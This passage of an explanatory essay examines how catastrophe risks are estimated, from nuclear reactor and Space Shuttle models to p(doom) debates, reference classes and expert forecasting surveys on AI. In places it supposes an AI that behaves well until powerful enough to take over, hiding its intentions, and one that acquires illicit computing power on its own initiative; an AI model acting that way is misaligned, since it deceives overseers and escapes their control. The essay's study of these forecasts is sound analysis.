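The evidence against the models is stronger for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity. Sornette and colleagues report that typical models put the probability of such an accident at no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which implies an expected 0.1 to 0.15 accidents by 2012. There were two, even counting Fukushima only once. If the models were right, the chance of that many was about 1% or less. The researchers call the discrepancy worrying but warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few cases.

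A larger dataset covers 99 nuclear incidents that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. Their costs followed a power law, and incidents costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the risk curve from the 1970s implied. The dataset mixes different kinds of nuclear facility, so this isn't a clean test of the reactor models. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but the proportion that became very costly didn't change noticeably. Safety measures seem to have been better at preventing incidents than at stopping them from getting worse.

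*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) says that studies comparing such models with experience have almost universally found that they greatly underestimate the risk.

### The Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle began flying in 1981, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to collectSPACE. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million using the managers' figure and 39% using the engineers' figure.

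The managers seem to have reached their number by judgement rather than with a detailed model, so it mainly shows what can happen without one. NASA's safety office later used a full model to recalculate the risk of the early flights. It got 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. These figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in 25 flights, and there was one. If the figures were right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%, so the record is compatible with them but doesn't confirm them.

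Hamlin (2011) explains in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that this kind of recalculation draws on 30 years of flights, so the analysts knew about dangers that became obvious only after the accidents. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA wasn't addressing its main causes. The risk fell substantially after the Challenger and Columbia accidents revealed those causes, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

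Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, note that most new rockets also fail much more often on early flights than the models predict. The models usually describe a mature rocket, whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed.

### Finding weak points

Defenders of these models say that calculating the total isn't the models' main purpose. Sornette and colleagues note that specialists have long used them as a basis for technical discussion between regulators and industry, and don't regard the result as the true risk. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, describes fault trees as good at revealing unexpected weaknesses, but says they gave realistic odds only with enough data and imagination.

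An analysis can identify the weak points correctly even when its total is wrong. If every failure rate in a list of single faults is five times too low, the total is five times too low, but the most dangerous fault is still at the top. Rasmussen's team found that human error, testing and maintenance often contributed more to the failure of a safety system than broken hardware did. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators who had misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. According to the NRC's history, that accident saved the study from irrelevance.

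A risk model can leave out a danger or rank the known ones wrongly. In the mid-1990s NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 120 per flight, FlightGlobal reported. That estimate held up fairly well, as one shuttle was lost in the next 61 flights. But analysts had attributed 90% of the danger during ascent to the boosters and main engines, and Columbia's fatal damage came from a piece of foam that broke off its fuel tank and hit the wing. One accident doesn't prove the ranking wrong, but making the boosters and engines safer would not have prevented this one.

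Engineers therefore don't rely on the models alone. In its reply to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC's advisory committee pointed out that reactors have several layers of protection and large safety margins, partly to allow for uncertainties.

### Scoring near misses

Lewis's review recommended that the NRC study real faults more closely, and in 1979 the agency set up what is now the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if other things had gone wrong too. If a plant loses outside power, for example, analysts calculate the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed.

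When a part has been out of order for some time, analysts calculate how much that raised the chance of an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of an emergency cooling pump found to have been broken for six months. Analysts set the pump's chance of working to zero in their model and see how much the risk of core damage rises.

At the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in a backup diesel generator. The NRC lists this as a precursor from April 2024 that lasted 195 days. To be listed, a fault like this must raise the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Suppose a plant's core-damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year when the generator works and 3 in 100,000 when it doesn't. Over 195 days, the fault would add 2/100,000 × 195/365, or about 11 in a million, to the probability of core damage.

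Adding up such scores gives another estimate of the accident rate. If 1,000 reactor-years produce 50 near misses that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage and one that had a 1 in 100 chance, the scores add up to 0.015, or 1.5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The most serious event contributes twice as much as the other 50 together, so the result depends heavily on how well analysts score the worst cases.

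Near misses provide evidence long before the first catastrophe, and they can reveal a path to disaster that the model's builders overlooked. But analysts score near misses using an event tree, so if they don't know how a fault could lead to disaster, they will score it too low or not at all. The same problem affects the use of AI incidents as precursors.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

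A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the probability is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability, making the total about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the report had put the chance at 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

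A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Good experts also make errors when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

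One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster there, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At that level, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the physicists have made a mistake.

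The hardest number to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues say they have very little idea how likely a catastrophe at the Large Hadron Collider would be if the safety argument were flawed. They think it would be overly bold to put the probability below 0.15% without a substantial argument, but they don't have much of an argument for a higher figure either. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the catastrophe likely, since there may be other reasons to think it won't happen. The Brookhaven argument was flawed because it didn't account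 for the anthropic shadow, and the collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Yet their corrected upper bound, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original.

The answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. Mistakes that could lead to a retraction are fairly common, but many will have little effect on the risk, and the much more serious ones that hide a real danger are rarer. An analyst who combines the frequency of all these mistakes with the seriousness of the dangerous ones will overestimate the risk.

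Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments. For example, physicists who studied the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. They also argued that black holes would be harmless even if they didn't evaporate, because very dense stars have survived bombardment by cosmic rays. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments that rely on the same theory or data can fail together, just as backup generators can.

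## Whether an AI catastrophe has a reference class

People who work on AI often quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will end in disaster. Lina Khan said hers was 15% when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and she considered that optimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom), and that "doom" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of power by humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Reactor engineers could build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps and generators, but nobody has a comparable record for an AI catastrophe. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can justify a number without one.

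### The case against basing policy on a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: counting similar past cases, deducing the answer from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

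Counting past accidents works well for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that switching to another reasonable set of accidents might change the estimate by 20%. Counting is harder for political events. No country had left the euro when Greece came close to doing so in 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and consider extinction from AI far more unusual than anything on Tetlock's list. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the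 forecasters' main uncertainties.

A good theory can make up for a missing record, as it does for large asteroids. With AI, no equation predicts how the technology will progress or how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they're right, their estimate doesn't show whether people would stay in control of such an AI.

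That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't think a forecaster's track record helps much, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction.

They also argue that a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the open release of AI models, for example, the people and companies that would have benefited can fairly ask where the probability came from. The answer matters because, with eight billion lives at risk, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000.

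Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events. They are content for researchers and companies to use such forecasts, and accept that better ones might become possible. Wide disagreement between experts wouldn't be enough to rule the numbers out. The Yucca Mountain experts' estimates differed by a factor of 20, but critics could check the ages and positions of the volcanoes behind each one, whereas it's harder to see what they could check in a p(doom) of 15%.

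### Priors from species, inventions and product recalls

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for reference classes anyway, to get a prior that a forecaster could adjust for whatever is special about AI. Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually work this way. The table shows the chance of extinction within fifty years that each class implies for superhuman AI.

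| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, exploding stars, bioweapons and others | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated to everyone | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | Almost 0–59% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions caused so far (none) | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
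| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0–67% |

Some of these figures are very weak. None of the curves that Freitas-Groff fitted to deaths from AI incidents passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he advises great scepticism about extrapolating them. The highest figure for known threats comes from extending a power law for bioterrorism to eight billion deaths.

How the classes are combined matters as much as what they contain. Freitas-Groff's weighted average, which gives the most weight to newly capable species, is 3.75%. His weighted geometric mean, which gives less influence to the highest values, is 0.03%. Depending on how he interprets and combines the classes, his prior for human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The top of that range is about 1,700 times the bottom, compared with a factor of nine for the return period of super-eruptions.

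Critics call this problem "reference class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a given number. Most of the classes don't support a probability above one half, so someone who gives one would have to rely mainly on what humans did to the largest animals.

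The definition of catastrophe also changes the result. His priors for the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control run from 5% to 60%. These are much higher than his priors for extinction, partly because past inventions have often transformed society but never ended it.

### How closely do species and inventions resemble AI?

Warnings about AI often compare humans with gorillas, whose survival now depends more on us than on them. About half of all species of the largest land animals died out after humans arrived. In the Americas and Australia, where people appeared suddenly, 62% to 80% were lost, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the fear that AI will improve too quickly for people to adapt.

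But humans are a single case. There are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average share of megafauna that a species wipes out falls from 50% for humans alone to 6% if the reference class is all great apes, and to 0.1% if it is all 450 or so primate species. We can't tell from fossils which of these groups AI belongs in.

The extinctions also took tens of thousands of years. To get a figure for fifty years, Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species, which reduces the estimates based on humans to zero. The other half goes to the assumption that time should be measured in computations instead of years, in which case AI could do all the damage within fifty years. Another difference is that people design and test AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence over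 how humans developed.

Inventions are a more obvious reference class for AI. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could imagine a story ending in extinction. None of them caused extinction, so he applied the Jeffreys prior with zero events. His estimate of 5% corresponds to nine broad categories of invention, and his estimate of 0.6% to 81 separate inventions. With Laplace's rule, the same counts would give 9% and 1.2%. The result therefore depends on how finely one divides the history of technology, and on a default prior that assumes a 50% chance of extinction before any data. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the result as an upper bound.

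Past inventions are also a weak guide to the risk from AI because they didn't pursue goals of their own, which is what people worry most that AI might do. Animals do pursue their own goals, but they are a weak guide too because nobody designed them.

### Does refusing to give a number avoid the problem?

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, Molly Hickman (2024) argues that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has a forecast in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

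Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as a restriction that halves its probability. If that probability is *p*, the expected saving is 0.5 × *p* × 1,000, or 500*p*, times the cost of the restriction, so the restriction is worth its cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive has acted as if *p* were lower than that, even if no one has stated a probability. But a government could also reject the restriction for another reason, such as believing that the state has no right to impose it. The reply that decisions imply a probability therefore answers objections based on costs and benefits, but not objections based on legitimacy.

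A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions, it's also hard to be confident that restrictions would make things worse. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. In their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say it needs a stronger justification. This is a political principle, and people who think survival matters more than freedom to publish AI models may reject it.

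Another reader pointed out that a single p(doom) can't guide policy, because policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk. For an asteroid, we can estimate the danger if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them. The calculation above assumed that the restriction would halve the risk.

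In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero, and they give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, objects to this line between grounded and speculative risks. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), it replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast, but sees this as a difference of degree.

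The group also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators played down COVID-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. It objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain of safety. One case that turned out badly can't show how often such warnings come true, and the group itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910.

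Uncertainty is no reason to pick a high number either. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and modestly gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years. The real figure is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's estimate is about 700 times too high. Even spreading belief evenly over the possibilities can give surprising results. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model of AI risk with several layers of protection and argues that indifference about the layers implies a higher probability of doom than one might first suggest.

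Hickman thinks these forecasts are most useful to policymakers for finding precursors, the events that would come before a catastrophe. She imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk of extinction to 1 in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

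The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after one, already gives 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman seems not to have intended it, but this is a good argument for her side, because someone who had only called the risk "negligible" could not have noticed the mistake.

### Why more data might not settle it

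*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't arrive at a single justified probability for such a catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it as evidence comes in, as they do for asteroid impacts.

New evidence changes the odds between two theories according to Bayes' rule:

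new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under theory 1) / (probability of the evidence under theory 2).

Suppose one theory is that AI will behave well until it is powerful enough to take over, and another is that it will stay under control. Both predict no catastrophe this year, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and another year without a catastrophe barely changes the odds between the two theories.

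The prior odds must then come from somewhere else. The essay uses a branch of mathematics in which a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit in the computer program needed to state it. But the program's length depends on the programming language, which the essay compares to the concepts people use to think about AI. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has likened building advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid. A disaster may take many more words to describe in one set of concepts than in the other.

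Suppose, for example, that the takeover theory needs 100 bits in one language and the safe theory needs 105, and that these lengths are swapped in another language. If these are the only two theories, a user of the first language starts with odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1, in favour of takeover, a probability of 97%. A user of the second starts at 3%. They will stay that far apart as long as the evidence fits both theories equally well. The length of a program that translates between the two languages limits how far apart their starting odds can be.

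Evidence can even drive people further apart. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, while another may expect the scare to prompt governments to regulate in time.

The argument shows less than the essay suggests. According to the essay, a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged, but this follows only if both theories predict those thousand years. If a theory gives disaster a steady 1% chance every year, a thousand quiet years would refute it, because their probability under that theory is less than 0.01%. The essay's mathematics assumes that the evidence can't distinguish between the theories. That may be true of a theory in which AI hides its intentions until the last moment, but critics can ask its proponents what else it predicts.

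Extinction is much easier to define than existential catastrophe, which some define in terms of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history could confirm that such a loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover later. Two forecasters who try to make this definition calculable may therefore estimate the probabilities of different events.

### Using a range instead of a number

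According to the essay, Bostrom looks for the best time to build superintelligence across values of p(doom) from 1% to 99%, rather than relying on one value. Statisticians call a general version of this approach imprecise probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the simple example of an evaluator who says a model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, instead of saying 40%. It also recommends telling decision makers how strong the knowledge behind an estimate is.

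The formal theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. A credible interval is also a range, but it comes from a single distribution that makes some values in it more likely than others. A credal set doesn't rank the distributions it contains, which suits someone who has no good reason to prefer one of Freitas-Groff's reference classes to another.

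However, a range may not lead to a decision. Suppose the restriction costs 1 and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the bottom of his range, the restriction saves 0.05 on average and isn't worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 6, the top of his range, the restriction saves about 83 and is worth adopting.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes one way to choose, which is to judge each option by its worst expected result within the set. The worst expected loss is 167 without the restriction and 84 with it, including its cost, so the restriction is the better option under this rule. It would still be better if it cost 80 times as much. But only the top of the range affects this choice. If the top were 1 in 1,000, the restriction would be the worse option, so the argument about p(doom)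 becomes an argument about how high the range should go.

The range matters less when a policy is useful at both ends. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such measures, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. The AI Futures Project supports several of them despite expecting a far more dangerous future. Open release of powerful models is harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would spread the means of defence if AI remains an ordinary technology, but concede that it could help unleash an uncontrolled superintelligence. The decision to release models openly therefore depends heavily on which end of the range is closer to the truth.

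### What evidence would narrow the range

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival camps agree in advance on a precursor and on whether it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. One of its examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing power on its own initiative.

Suppose such an event has a 50% chance of happening within five years under the takeover theory and a 5% chance under the safe theory. If it happens, the odds on takeover rise tenfold, and the person who started at 3% moves to 24%. After three independent precursors, she would be at 97%. If the event doesn't happen, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.9, because that outcome also had a 50% chance under the takeover theory. Someone who started at 97% would need to see 11 such events fail to happen to come down to 3%.

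A theory that connected measurable features of AI systems to the chance of losing control of them would let researchers calculate in advance how much a finding should change their probability estimate, as geologists did before the drilling near Yucca Mountain. It would also partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a theory.

They also want governments to collect better evidence on how people use AI and how it fails. The AI Incident Database, for example, takes its cases from news reports, so it contains what journalists chose to cover. They also support joint research projects between people with opposing views of AI. The participants would have to agree on what a result means before they see it. Otherwise both camps could claim a result such as new security flaws as support for their existing views.

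## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so most published probabilities are people's judgments. The best-known attempt to collect them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had been selected for their strong records on short-range forecasting questions, and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in writing in teams and revised them. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

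The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of them said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

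The two sides had four months to persuade each other and hardly moved. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. As support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants partly blamed the format, and one recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback. The announcement also says that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their forecasts seem to reflect their general outlook as well as the evidence about AI.

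The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. This change of definition reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about 170 to 32.

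### Scoring a forecast for 2100

The organisers of the 2022 tournament couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so for those beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. She enters both numbers, and her reciprocal score depends on the second.

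Reciprocal scoring is based on the idea that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the right answer. It has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some practical tests, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. The two doubt the first assumption for AI because there is so little evidence to find. The second may no longer hold, since anyone in a new tournament can look up the medians from 2022.

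Participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This would favour the superforecasters' figures if people who predict others' views well also tend to predict events well. But superforecasters scored higher than experts at predicting others' views only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have known their colleagues better.

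### Who answers, and how the question is worded

Surveys reach more people than tournaments but usually require much less work from each person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which included several differently worded questions about extinction. In one, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Since half of the respondents said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Quoting the mean as the typical researcher's view therefore overstates that view about threefold.

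In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk almost the same question. Soares gave the talk, arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Kestin then questioned him. Among the 89 people who answered both before the event and about an hour later, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. A third of them raised their estimates, including nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject but none of the ten self-described experts.

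The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, an assumption the 2023 survey didn't include. We can't tell how much of the gap between 5% and 50% comes from the audience, the added assumption or AI progress between the two surveys.

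Self-selection affects expert samples too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning the arguments may have persuaded the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject.

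The format in which people give a probability can greatly change their estimate. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds after seeing examples of unlikely events. A researcher at the institute expected the format to affect the tournament's own participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a thousandth of this effect, a factor of 750, would be as large as many of the disagreements about AI.

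### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds of the Delphi method between September and November 2025. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. Experts assessed only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

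On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level if governments and organisations took no additional measures against AI risks. With practical and cost-effective measures, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe overall.

| Risk | No new measures | 95% interval | Practical measures |
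|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | – |

The intervals show how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, and the intervals don't reflect that range of opinion. The experts also answered no seed questions, so there is no measure of how well calibrated they were.

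Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the two highest figures as roughly a 20% risk of harm that "could kill millions". The study's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of over $100 billion, a global loss of privacy or the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert could therefore give a risk a 20% probability without expecting it to kill anyone.

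The financial threshold is especially low compared with the others. The scale labels a loss of $100 billion or more "economic collapse", although $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. It is unclear from the published scale whether smaller losses can be added together. If they can, losing $20 billion a year for five years would reach the threshold.

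### What the 24 probabilities imply together

Suppose that 18 of the risks have exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the other six have 5%, and all are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 is then

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 0.89, or 89%.

Perhaps few of the experts realised that their answers could imply this. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. Some categories overlap, so a terrorist making a biological weapon with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competition between developers and failures of governance are also on the list, and they could make several other catastrophes more likely at once.

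Suppose, as a simple model, that there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, every risk is twice as likely as before, and if it isn't, none of the catastrophes can happen. Each risk still has a 10% or 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to 50%. If there is only a 25% chance that AI is dangerous, and every risk is four times as likely when it is, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to 25%. That chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely single risk, which was 21.5% in the survey.

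Disagreement between experts has the same effect. If half of them gave every risk twice the average probability and the other half gave zero, their individual estimates of the chance of at least one catastrophe would average 50%, even if every expert considered the risks independent. Multiplying a panel's averages together assumes that every expert holds the average view on every risk.

The expected *number* of risks that reach the catastrophic level is 18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1, whether or not the risks are correlated. If they are independent, one, two or three will usually reach that level. If they are strongly correlated, probably none will, but a great many might.

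The forecasts cover the period to September 2030, so researchers will be able to check many of them by 2031. If there has been no catastrophe, this will be fairly strong evidence against the independent version, which gave that outcome only an 11% chance. It will be much weaker evidence against the version with a 25% chance of catastrophe, under which five years without one was the likely outcome. A global breakdown of trust will be much harder to check than deaths or financial losses, and people may disagree about whether AI was the cause.

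### How the threshold changes the answer

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes another Forecasting Research Institute project, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a round in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

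The panel also considered a far worse catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The forecasters answered this question separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares answers from the three studies with the same deadline of 2030.

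| Respondents | Threshold | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 21.5% (mean) |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% of humanity | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 10% of humanity | 0.35% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 10% of humanity | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 10% of humanity | 0.01% |

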